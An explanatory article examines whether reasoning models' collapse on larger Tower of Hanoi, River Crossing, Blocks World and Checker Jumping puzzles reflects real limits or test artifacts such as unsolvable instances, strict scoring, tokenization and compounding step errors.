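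Su and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 for one move at a time, using a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. Accuracy collapsed at a smaller puzzle size than when the models wrote the whole solution at once, and the models again got stuck in loops. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Working in single steps does not always lead to failure, however. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a differently designed system completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake.

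### Why thinking tokens fall

Apple's researchers interpreted the drop in thinking tokens near the point of collapse as a fundamental limit. Many critics thought the models were just giving up. Goedecke argues that past eight or nine disks, the test becomes whether a model can find a shortcut rather than whether it can work through the sequence. Chan considers the drop a sign of good judgment, because a model that recognizes that a task is long and error-prone should look for an alternative.

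Some newer models also use fewer tokens on harder mathematics problems, which don't require long lists of moves. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into four difficulty levels. From the lowest level to the highest, average output in failed attempts fell from 101,700 to 73,900 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens, which suggests they abandoned each line of reasoning sooner.

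Other results do not fit this pattern. *OckBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models generally used more tokens on harder problems, and often used a great many on problems they rarely solved. On Tower of Hanoi, Igbinedion and colleagues found that failed attempts were longer when they included statements about lack of room. If giving up made replies short, these attempts should have been shorter, although the attempts with and without such statements may have come from different mixes of models and puzzle sizes.

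Another possibility is that reasoning length is a habit from training and doesn't track difficulty very well. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained transformers from scratch on the written steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding a path through a maze. This gave them an exact measure of how much work each maze required. On unfamiliar kinds of maze, the length of a model's reasoning was only loosely related to that measure, and mainly where the mazes resembled the training data.

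Reasoning models may have acquired a similar habit. Chan points out that their training rewards them for solving mathematics problems and writing code, not for carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model further on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length, and such complaints became less than half as common. Accuracy also improved more than it did after training on correct solutions that weren't filtered this way, so practice at the puzzle was probably not the only reason for the improvement. Such a habit explains why length might stop rising on unfamiliar puzzles, but not why it should fall.

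Chan and Lisan al Gaib saw Claude skip the working and go straight to the list of moves. This would shorten its thinking and make its first mistake come early, and Apple's researchers observed both. However, they also found complete but incorrect solutions in Claude's thinking at eight disks and above, so Claude did not always skip the working.

The stepwise test helps here because the number of moves per request stayed the same at every puzzle size. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues warn that total token use is misleading in this setup, since a run that fails early uses few tokens. They therefore looked at average tokens per request, which rose with puzzle size and then dropped once the puzzles became too hard. The models had no long list to avoid, so something else must have shortened their reasoning. The researchers think the model implicitly recognized that the task was beyond it, but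 their data would look the same if it had merely stopped checking its moves.

Whatever caused the drop in tokens, more thinking might not have helped. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared short and long attempts at the same questions and found that accuracy on the hardest ones was low at every length. The drop may therefore be a result of failure rather than its cause. Reading the models' reasoning would be the obvious way to check, but OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3-mini, the model in which Shojaee and colleagues report the largest drop. They report the smallest drop in Claude.

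## Unsolvable instances, ambiguous instructions and strict scoring

A flawed test can also produce a low score. Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and critics objected to the wording of its prompts and to its scoring. Similar problems in other tests suggest how much such flaws can affect scores.

### Why six pairs cannot cross

In River Crossing, an actor may be with a rival agent only if the actor's own agent is there too, and the boat cannot cross empty. In the June version of Apple's experiments, the boat could hold three people in every puzzle with four or more actor-agent pairs.

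Opus and Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a boat for four or more people can take any number of pairs across, but a smaller boat that holds k people can take at most 2k − 1 pairs. That is three pairs for a two-person boat and five for a three-person boat.

Between trips, everyone is on one bank or the other. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. All six agents start on the left and end on the right. The boat holds only three people, so at some point between trips the agents must be split between the banks.

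The first trip that splits the agents between the banks carries at most three of them, so at most three pairs are then on the right bank. Someone has to bring the boat back. If the agents are to stay split, each bank must still hold only complete pairs after the return trip, so the boat must carry exactly one pair. That leaves at most two pairs on the right and at least four on the left.

The next trip can take one pair across, but that only restores the earlier position. The alternative is to take all the remaining agents at once, but there are at least four of them and the boat seats only three. If all the agents go back to the left bank instead, the same limits apply to the next attempt. Six pairs therefore cannot all cross. With five pairs, only three agents remain on the left at this point, so they fit in the boat.

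A computer search could easily have caught the problem. By the formula Utsho and colleagues give, N pairs and a boat have 2^(2N + 1) possible positions, including unsafe ones. For six pairs that is 8,192 positions, and a computer can search all of them in a moment.

Every reply to an unsolvable puzzle either counted as a failure or was excluded from the sample. Opus and Lawsen write that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they quote no reply in which a model did so.

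### A retest on solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of River Crossing, with two to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people. They ran each version ten times. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and it had little trouble with two-person boats. It struggled with four and especially five pairs in a three-person boat, where it also used the most tokens.

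The puzzle's structure helps explain this. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one more pair to the right bank. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings without search. With five pairs and a three-person boat, every solution must reach a position with exactly two pairs on the right bank, and the other three agents then cross together. Solutions for four pairs are slightly less constrained.

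Dellibarda Varela and colleagues likewise place five pairs at a boundary where solutions are rare and hard to find. However, they then describe puzzles with a three-person boat and more than five pairs as having more solutions, which contradicts their own condition.

The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and so is the number of moves, since the 100-pair puzzle takes far more moves than the five-pair one. The 100-pair result also shows that a reasoning model can carry out a simple repeated procedure for nearly 200 moves. But Apple did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the retest does not show how the models Apple did test would have done on the same puzzles.

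### How much of the River Crossing result survives

Shojaee and colleagues are right that the models they tested already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so neither unsolvability nor a shortage of tokens can explain the failure.

Occasional slips cannot explain the River Crossing failures either. If errors are independent, a solver that completes 11 moves less than 4% of the time gets fewer than about three in four moves right. Yet the same models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves, which requires over 99% accuracy per move, so something about River Crossing itself gave them trouble.

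The results are much weaker evidence about how performance changes as a puzzle grows. Only four valid sizes remain, from two pairs to five, and the boat gains a seat between three pairs and four. Three pairs is also the most that a two-person boat can get across, so the models failed on a puzzle that was small but tightly constrained. The results still show that the models could not solve a short planning problem, but not that they had a working method and lost it as N increased. Gemini's success with two-person boats also suggests that not all reasoning models shared this weakness.

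### Asking for more than the test checks

Apple's original Blocks World prompt told the model to "find the minimum sequence of moves". The simulator checked only that the moves were legal and produced the right arrangement, so a longer solution would also have passed.

Opus and Lawsen argue that a model following the instruction would look for the shortest solution, because it could not know that a longer one was acceptable. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Finding a solution close to the shortest takes time roughly proportional to the number of blocks. In the revised version of the paper, the prompt asks only for "the sequence of moves", but the main text still describes the goal as finding the minimum number of moves.

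The complaint about the wording is fair, but the argument about difficulty is less convincing. NP-hardness concerns arbitrary arrangements of blocks, while Apple used one regular pattern. Every puzzle started with two alphabetical stacks, which the solver had to combine into a single stack that alternated between the two. A solver that noticed the pattern would not need to search for the shortest solution at every size.

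Dropping the word "minimum" might not make the puzzle easy, though. The simplest quick method is to set each block down separately and then build the goal, which needs more room than Apple's three stacks provide. To measure the effect of the wording, researchers would have to test the same model on the same puzzles with and without the word.

The original Checker Jumping prompt also asked for the shortest solution, but this made no difference because every solution to that puzzle has the same length.

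Tests of the same puzzle can also use different rules. Shojaee and colleagues apply the River Crossing safety rule in the boat as well as on the banks, while the formal rules that Utsho and colleagues give cover only the banks. Under the banks-only rule, an actor may cross with a rival agent if the actor's own agent is waiting on the other side, so the same list of moves could pass one test and fail the other.

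### All-or-nothing scoring

Both groups mark a whole run as failed if it contains a single illegal move. This strict scoring can make a gradual decline look abrupt. If strict scoring were the only cause of a collapse, giving partial credit should remove it.

Logic-grid puzzles make this easy to check. In a typical one, the solver uses clues to fill in a table with the occupant, pet and drink for each of several houses, and each value appears exactly once. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on such puzzles and tested it on 700 others, scoring both complete puzzles and individual cells.

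Between the large and extra-large puzzles, the share of complete solutions fell from 78% to 20%, and the share of correct cells fell from 88% to 41%. On puzzles with six houses and five attributes, the model solved none of 27 and got 20% of the cells right. Arranging the values at random would get about 17% right. Answers that the researchers could not read also lowered the cell score, but accuracy clearly fell steeply even with partial credit.

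Partial credit can also mislead. In *WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026), a player has to find a secret word, and after each guess learns how the guess ranks in closeness of meaning. Rank 1 is the word itself. For puzzles a player fails to solve, the researchers calculate

proximity = 1 − log(r) / log(C),

where r is the best rank the player reached and C is the size of the vocabulary, about 317,000 words.

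Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solved 36% of 50 puzzles, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 8%. The smaller model nevertheless had the higher proximity score, 0.644 against 0.622. One likely reason is that each score covers only the puzzles that model failed, and the larger model's failures would tend to be harder puzzles. Random guessing solved no puzzles but still scored 0.417, so a partial score means little without a comparison to chance.

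Apple's tests also used only one starting position and one goal for each puzzle at each size, which can make a failure look more general than it is. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at four blocks when the researchers turned off random sampling, but at about 30 blocks when it was on. Without sampling, a model normally gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so one wrong solution produces a score of zero.

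### Finding the answer and checking it against a key

Before scoring a reply, a program has to find the answer in it. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested how much this step affects the scores of reasoning models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% when the program looked for a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", and 33.3% with a looser rule. It scored 95.0% when the researchers gave its reasoning back to it, followed by "Answer:", and took the answer from its short reply.

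The extra request might have given the model another chance to solve the problem. To check this, the researchers had other models produce the final answer from Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 86.3% this way, compared with 87.1% for Qwen3-32B itself, so most of the answers must already have been in the reasoning.

A fault of this kind probably did not cause the collapse in Apple's experiments. Apple's program recognized move lists in several formats and removed comments from them. It also gave nearly perfect scores on small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, so a fault could explain the collapse only if it became much worse as the lists grew longer. This could happen if a model abbreviated a long list, for example, but then the list would also be incomplete.

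Apple's simulators accept any valid solution to a puzzle, but many other tests compare the reply with a single stored answer. An automated check in *SymStep* (2026) found two logic-grid puzzles that each had two valid solutions. With only one solution in the answer key, a model could satisfy every clue and still be marked wrong.

Ali and colleagues report a much larger set of apparently similar failures, but these are not good evidence that the key rejected valid answers. Of the 113 extra-large puzzles their model got wrong, they label 56 "solver-consistent", by which they mean that the output satisfies the constraints without matching the key. But their example assigns the same house style and the same flower to two houses, which the rules forbid. Their solver also relies on the model's own transcription of the clues, so it can miss a mistake in reading them. And if a puzzle has only one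 solution, no other answer can satisfy all its clues.

### Format failures and filtering

Ali and colleagues also counted failures caused by missing or badly formatted answers. Of 184 failures, 40 had no usable output, 35 had the wrong column headings, such as "Sport" instead of "FavoriteSport", and nine had rows with too few values. Some failures on the extra-large puzzles fall into more than one category, so between 75 and 84 failures, or 41% to 46%, involved at least one of these problems.

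The table shows how accuracy would change if the researchers left these replies out.

| Puzzle size | Puzzles | Solved | Missing or badly formatted | Accuracy | Accuracy without those replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 224 | 205 | 12 | 92% | 97% |
| Medium | 196 | 174 | 15 | 89% | 96% |
| Large | 138 | 108 | 9 | 78% | 84% |
| Extra-large | 142 | 29 | 39 to 48 | 20% | 28% to 31% |

Accuracy still drops sharply on the extra-large puzzles, so format problems explain only part of the decline. Some answers may be missing because the model reached its 8,192-token output limit, rather than because of format problems.

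McDonald and Emami found that reasoning models sometimes lost credit in the word game because they replied with several words or added formatting marks. Rescoring the replies without the marks gave mixed results, and the marks did not fully explain the differences between models.

Apple's filtering of badly formatted replies can bias the results in either direction. It makes a model look better if the excluded replies were mostly wrong, as the million-step Tower of Hanoi experiment suggests, but worse if they contained correct solutions in another format.

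Suppose a model attempts 25 puzzles and the filter removes three replies for incorrect formatting. If four of the remaining 22 are correct, the reported accuracy is 18%. Over all 25 attempts, accuracy would be 16% if the three removed replies were all wrong and 28% if they were all right.

Apple's published percentages do not show how many replies the filter removed, a number that matters most for large puzzles. In the logic-grid test, missing and badly formatted replies rose from about 7% of attempts on large puzzles to around 30% on extra-large ones. If the same happened in Apple's experiments, the filter removed the most replies at the sizes where accuracy collapsed.

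## How text is split into tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, not letters or digits, and token boundaries often don't match the boundaries between the disks, positions or letters in a puzzle. If this mismatch causes a model's mistakes, they are weak evidence that it lacks the right procedure, even when the puzzle is solvable, clearly worded and fairly scored.

### From text to tokens

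Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. The method starts with single bytes, which in plain English text are single characters. It finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats until it has a large vocabulary. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order.

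Suppose the body of text contains only the words "aab", "aab" and "ab". The pair a + b occurs three times and a + a only twice, so "ab" becomes a token first. The most common pair is then a + ab, which becomes "aab". With these two joins, the tokenizer splits the string "abaabb" into "ab", "aab" and "b". The model receives three token numbers, so to count the three a's in the string it must have learned that the first token contains one a, the second two and the third none.

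Numbers cause similar trouble. Meta's Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0", which do not match the number's millions, thousands and units. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 among the models with single tokens for multi-digit numbers, while Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models up to version 2.5 give each digit its own token.

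In the notation of Apple's Tower of Hanoi prompt, [10, 0, 2] moves disk 10 from peg 0 to peg 2. DeepSeek-R1 can write "10" as one token. A Qwen 2.5 model writes "1" and then "0", which are also its tokens for disk 1 and peg 0, so it has to use the commas to tell where each number ends. Tokenizers also often join a comma, space or bracket to a neighboring character, so a move's tokens may not match its three numbers.

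### Counting letters inside tokens

In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the term "token awareness" for whether a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, contains a given property of the token, such as the letters in it. If a tokenizer splits "Strawberry" into "Straw" and "berry", and neither embedding records the number of r's, even a correct counting procedure will start from bad information. They argue that the same problem affects a model's notes, because a model cannot pass on an intermediate result that its tokens express poorly.

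They tested this by changing the format of the input and measuring accuracy. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini counted letters in random strings of a's and b's. They prompted it to go through each string step by step and keep a running count. The table shows its accuracy at counting a's, and each figure is based on 1,000 strings.

| Format | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
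|---|---|---|---|
| Raw string | 45.7% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Letters separated by spaces | 58.4% | 24.9% | 10.9% |
| Letters separated by commas and spaces | 55.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| Extra separators, so each letter is its own token | 96.8% | 81.6% | 56.1% |

The task is the same in every row, but the format changed accuracy on the longest strings by more than 50 percentage points. When the model answered without writing out its steps, the format made much less difference, and accuracy on the longest strings was below 14% in every format for both letters.

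Other models also did better with separated letters, though the best format varied. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted correctly 51% of the time when the strings were raw, 91% with commas and spaces, and 87% with extra separators. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra separators led Claude to write longer notes, which caused further errors.

They also tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on raw strings of 30 to 40 letters, and it got 50% right. GPT-4o-mini did better when each letter was its own token, scoring 56% for a's and 71% for b's. They conclude that extra reasoning does not make up for a poor tokenizer. However, they did not test o1 with one token per letter, and GPT-4o-mini scored under 3% on raw strings. Reasoning therefore seems to have made up for much of the poor tokenization, although the two models differ in other ways.

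In the o1 replies that Zhang and colleagues print, the model wrote the string out one letter at a time and numbered each occurrence of the letter it was counting. This gets around the original tokens but adds a long copying task, and in one reply o1 counted 27 when the answer was 26.

### Replacing a word with itself

The same text can also correspond to several token sequences. A vocabulary may contain both "February" and " February", with a leading space, and a model can write "unbelievable" as one token or as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, tested whether models recognize such sequences as the same word. They put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, excluding very common words, and told models to replace the bracketed words and leave the rest unchanged. Sometimes a model replaced a word's tokens with different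 tokens that spelled the same word. They call this a phantom edit.

Ayoobi and colleagues ran more than 11,000 replacement trials on open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from 270 million to 30 billion parameters. Phantom edits occurred in all four families and persisted in the larger models. The researchers chart the rate for each model but give no overall figure, calling it only "non-trivial". When they blocked the tokens responsible, the rate fell to between 0% and about 5%, and the models made more genuine replacements.

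Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models were able to replace these words but failed because of how the text was tokenized. But simple copying could produce similar results. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space before it, so a model that copies the word and drops the brackets would normally use the token that includes the space. Blocking that token also prevents copying, so it would push the model toward a new word whatever the original cause. In a separate analysis of Gemma3-4B, 72% of phantom edits swapped one single token for another, which Ayoobi and colleagues attribute to pairs of tokens that differ only in the leading space.

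The experiment also differs from a long puzzle because it requires no series of dependent steps. Ayoobi and colleagues leave the effect on multi-step reasoning to future work.

### How well models cope with unfamiliar tokens

Models can often read text that is split into tokens quite differently from their training data. Zheng and colleagues split the input in unusual ways and tested three models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its usual performance when the splits were random and 91% when every character was a separate token. Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and 79%, and the weakest of the three, OLMo 2 7B, kept 73% and 62%. If stronger models generally handle unusual splits better, as these results suggest, the effect on the models Apple tested may be fairly small.

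Long numbers are an exception. Llama 3.1 8B got 36.5% of ten-digit additions and subtractions right with its usual tokens, and 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits from the right. This split 8492079913 into 8, 492, 079 and 913 instead of 849, 207, 991 and 3, so the groups matched the thousands, millions and billions. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still describes the tokenization of numbers as a "persistent bottleneck".

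The tokens a model writes may matter more than those it reads. Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on three-digit addition and varied the input and output tokens separately. Networks that wrote the sum digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, whether they read single digits or whole numbers. Networks that had to write the sum as one token learned less reliably. Input still made some difference for these networks, the best of which averaged 99% accuracy with single-digit input and 85% with whole numbers.

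In a Tower of Hanoi solution with up to nine disks, every number has one digit, and both kinds of tokenizer treat single digits the same way. Because puzzle solutions are long, the difference between the tokenizers could matter for move lists with multi-digit numbers.

### Why a fixed penalty only moves the threshold

Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability 0.995, and that awkward tokens cause errors on one in 200 of the moves it would otherwise get right. Its step accuracy falls to about 0.990, and its horizon length, the number of moves it can make with a 50% chance of no errors, falls from about 138 to 69. In Tower of Hanoi, halving the horizon length reduces the number of disks the solver can handle at a given success rate by about one. Here, it solves six disks 53% of the time, the same rate it previously achieved with seven.

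Awkward tokens would have to make the error rate per move about 16 times as high to move the collapse from twelve disks to eight. Blocks World and River Crossing are more sensitive to the error rate because their solutions grow roughly in proportion to N. Doubling the error rate would roughly halve the largest N a model can handle in those puzzles.

In this example, the tokens cause the same difficulty at every puzzle size, and accuracy falls because larger puzzles have more moves. The tokens therefore make accuracy collapse at a smaller size but do not explain why it depends on size. Removing awkward tokens would prevent the collapse if they were the only source of error, but experiments with cleaner tokens suggest that other errors remain.

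GPT-4o-mini's counting accuracy fell from 97% to 56% as the strings grew, even when each letter was its own token. Zhang and colleagues tested its sorting in two formats. As the number of letters rose from 5–10 to 15–20, accuracy fell from 25% to 0.4% with raw strings and from 32% to 1% with lists of separate letters.

A test by Raju and Netrapalli is closer to Apple's. They always used ten disks, gave them one-digit labels in random order, and asked for only the first part of the solution. The symbols stayed the same as they asked for more moves, but accuracy still collapsed in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that accuracy declined over long runs of a running-sum task. They used five-letter words and numbers of at most two digits to minimize tokenization errors, but the running total can exceed two digits, so the task does not completely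 rule out such errors.

Changing the representation can still move the threshold far. When Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash write numbers as polynomials, with a power of x marking each digit's place, it multiplied long numbers more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the place labels may not explain all of the improvement.

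The accuracy lost with raw strings may also grow with length. If each letter in the counting experiment is an independent step, and the shortest and longest strings typically have 15 and 35 letters, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy per letter falls from 99.8% to 98.4% with separate tokens and from about 95% to 89% with raw strings. The gap between the two formats therefore grows from about five percentage points to nine. A gap that grows with length would make a collapse steeper as well as earlier.

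### New symbols in larger puzzles

The argument for a fixed penalty also fails if larger puzzles contain symbols that smaller ones lack, because those symbols could cause extra errors from a particular size onward. For each of Apple's puzzles, the table shows the size at which a new kind of label is needed and the size at which accuracy collapsed.

| Puzzle | Labels in a move | First new kind of label | Collapse |
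|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disk and peg numbers | 10 disks (disk 10) | 7 to 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | color and position numbers | 5 of each color (position 10) | 4 of each color |
| River Crossing | a1, A1 and so on | 10 pairs (a10) | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | block letters and stack numbers | 27 blocks (after Z) | about 30 blocks |

In the first three puzzles, accuracy collapsed before any two-digit label appeared. Even in the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, two-digit labels are an unlikely cause of the early errors. In the shortest solution, disk 10 first moves on move 512, while the typical first error with ten disks came around move 100. By then, the number 10 would have appeared only in the prompt and in any notes about the position of the disks.

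Blocks World is the only puzzle where new labels could coincide with the collapse, because puzzles with more than 26 blocks need labels beyond the single letters A to Z. But these labels cannot explain the whole decline, since DeepSeek-R1 solved just 44% of the four-block puzzles.

The other labels are not new, but they could still cause trouble. In River Crossing, a1 is an actor and A1 is that actor's agent, so a model that confuses capital and small letters will misapply the safety rule. In Checker Jumping, Apple's prompt puts spaces between the checkers, but a model might write the row as "RRRR_BBBB" in its notes. GPT-4o-mini counted unbroken runs like this badly, and they get longer as N grows.

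A change of notation does not always help. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a Tower of Hanoi reply from Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off. The reply uses phrases such as "Move disk 1 from A to C" instead of bracketed numbers, but with seven disks, move 23 of 127 was still illegal. This is a single reply from a small model, with no matching attempt in Apple's notation.

Apple tested models with different tokenizers. DeepSeek-R1 has tokens for multi-digit numbers, while the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B is built on a Qwen model that splits these numbers. But the models also differ in size and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the tokens. Isolating it would require testing the same model on the same puzzles with only the labels changed. None of these studies did this, so it remains unknown how far the labels moved the threshold in any of the four puzzles.

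## How small step errors add up to a collapse

Even when token limits aren't a problem, a language model sometimes gets a step wrong, and a longer puzzle gives it more chances to make a mistake. This idea is easy to quantify, so it can be tested against Apple's results.

### The chance of an error-free run

If errors are independent and the solver never repairs them, the chance of completing T steps without a mistake is, as before, the step accuracy p raised to the power T:

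P(no errors) = p^T.

To find the longest task the solver can complete with success rate s, set p^T equal to s and take logarithms. This gives T × ln(p) = ln(s), so

T = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s = 0.5, T is the horizon length. When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon length.

Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula and emphasize that once step accuracy is high, a small improvement makes much longer tasks possible.

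| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Most disks solved at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 9 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 12 |

Making a tenth as many errors adds only three or four disks, because each disk doubles the length of the solution.

Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the success rate. A solver that gets each move right with probability 0.995 succeeds 86% of the time with five disks, 73% with six, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and 0.6% with ten. Whatever the step accuracy, a fall from 90% to 10% requires about 22 times as many moves, or about four and a half more disks. Step accuracy only determines where the fall occurs. If the number of moves grew in proportion to the puzzle's size, the puzzle would have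 to become about 22 times as large for the same fall, so accuracy would decline much more gradually.

Opus and Lawsen apply the formula to tokens instead of moves. A 10,000-token reply has a 37% chance of being perfect if accuracy is 99.99% per token, and less than a 0.005% chance if it is 99.9%. They note that other researchers have used this calculation to argue that language models have a fundamental limit, but object that the argument assumes models cannot adapt.

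A model can notice a mistake in its notes and correct it before answering. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls to a tenth, and it can complete about ten times as many steps with the same accuracy. Apple's tests allow such repairs in the notes but not in the final list of moves.

Models seem to rarely correct an answer once they have given it. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps and found that accuracy differed by about 43% on average between the shortest and the longest. Almost no model that gave a wrong first answer went on to give the right one. This measurement may miss errors that a model fixes before it states any answer.

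### Testing a constant error rate on Apple's results

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect results on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi imply a step accuracy of about 0.998. The table compares the results expected at that accuracy on larger puzzles with Claude's actual results. The actual results for seven and eight disks come from Marcus's account.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted with p = 0.998 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
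|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 94% | nearly all |
| 7 | 127 | 78% | under 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% | almost none |

The prediction fits well at seven disks and fails completely at eight. Bad luck cannot explain the difference, since a solver with a 60% success rate would fail 25 runs in a row less than once in a billion times. Good luck for Claude at five disks cannot explain it either. A model that solves 89% of five-disk puzzles would solve all 25 about one time in twenty, but it should still solve 38% of eight-disk puzzles.

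The position of the first error also conflicts with a constant error rate. With p = 0.998, the first error in failed eight-disk runs would come at about move 117 on average, but Shojaee and colleagues report about move 40 or 50. That implies an error on roughly 2% of moves, ten times the rate that fits the five-disk results. At 2%, the model would have solved only about half of the five-disk puzzles.

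The error rate must therefore have been higher on the larger puzzle or later in the run. Position in the run does not explain the errors by itself, because the models solved more than half of the puzzles that take about 100 moves, so they usually got past move 50 without a mistake when there were fewer disks. The moves were also nearly the same, because the first 127 moves of the eight-disk solution are the seven-disk solution with two pegs swapped. If the reported figures are roughly right, the models made nearly the same moves much less reliably when asked for eight disks. A change in behavior, such as skipping the working on long puzzles, would have this effect. A steady rise in the error rate with each disk would fit less well, because the first errors came later with ten disks than with eight.

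DeepSeek-R1's scores are closer to what a constant error rate per move would produce. Its 18.2% success rate with eight disks corresponds to an error on about 0.7% of moves, which predicts success rates of 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine. A model with a 3% success rate would fail all 25 runs more than 40% of the time, so a constant error rate is enough to explain the collapse at nine disks. However, at that rate, the first error in failed eight-disk runs would come at about move 93 on average, again later than reported.

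Length explains even less of the failure on the other puzzles. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color takes only 24 moves and, like the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, is too short for occasional slips to matter much. With p = 0.998, a model would solve it 95% of the time. The models almost always failed, and to fail that often through slips alone, they would have to get about one move in eight wrong. They must have had trouble with the individual steps or with finding a plan.

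Newer models also fail on some very short problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could not tell whether the string 11000 contains an even or an odd number of ones, or whether a short string of parentheses was balanced. The paper measures the "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. A single failure ends this horizon, so the examples show a model's worst cases rather than its usual performance.

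### Runs without random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

Some critics suggested that the collapse came from unlucky sampling, which becomes more likely as a reply gets longer. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It failed from eight disks onwards, one disk earlier than with sampling, and they concluded that sampling was not the main cause.

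The experiment suggests that unlucky draws were not the whole problem, but it does not rule out accumulated errors. At temperature zero, the model always picks the move it gives the highest probability, even when that move is wrong. A 255-move solution has more steps where this can happen than a 31-move solution. Here p is the share of steps at which the model's first choice is correct, and a perfect run still becomes less likely as the number of steps grows.

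The runs are also weak evidence about where the collapse begins, because without sampling each size effectively gets one trial. A model that solves 18% of eight-disk puzzles would fail a single trial 82% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues also tried their running-sum task at temperature zero, using 100 different sets of numbers. Accuracy declined in much the same way as with sampling, so accumulated errors do not depend on random draws. Apple's researchers also cite their results on short puzzles, which are a better argument against accumulation.

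### Error rates that grow with length

Raju and Netrapalli offer a reason why errors might become more frequent in longer tasks. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They assume that a model's attention is slightly inaccurate and that these inaccuracies add up over the text. The model writes a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. They derive the accuracy

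a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate and q is the number of plausible directions in which the model can go wrong. The symbols γ and Γ stand for the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. With q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this curve with a constant error rate, with both set to reach 50% at the same length.

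| Length relative to the 50% point | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | over 99.9% |
| One half | 71% | 94% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 16% |
| Four times | 6% | 4% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then falls faster, which is closer to the shape of Apple's curves. But the formula with q = 2 still cannot account for Claude's results. If Claude solved 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, the formula predicts that it would solve about 33% of those with eight disks. Larger values of q make the drop steeper, and with q = 6 the prediction falls to about 9%.

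Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fit most of the results well. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made the model follow a specific digit-by-digit algorithm, the formula fit again. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without that instruction, Gemini switched between methods depending on the length.

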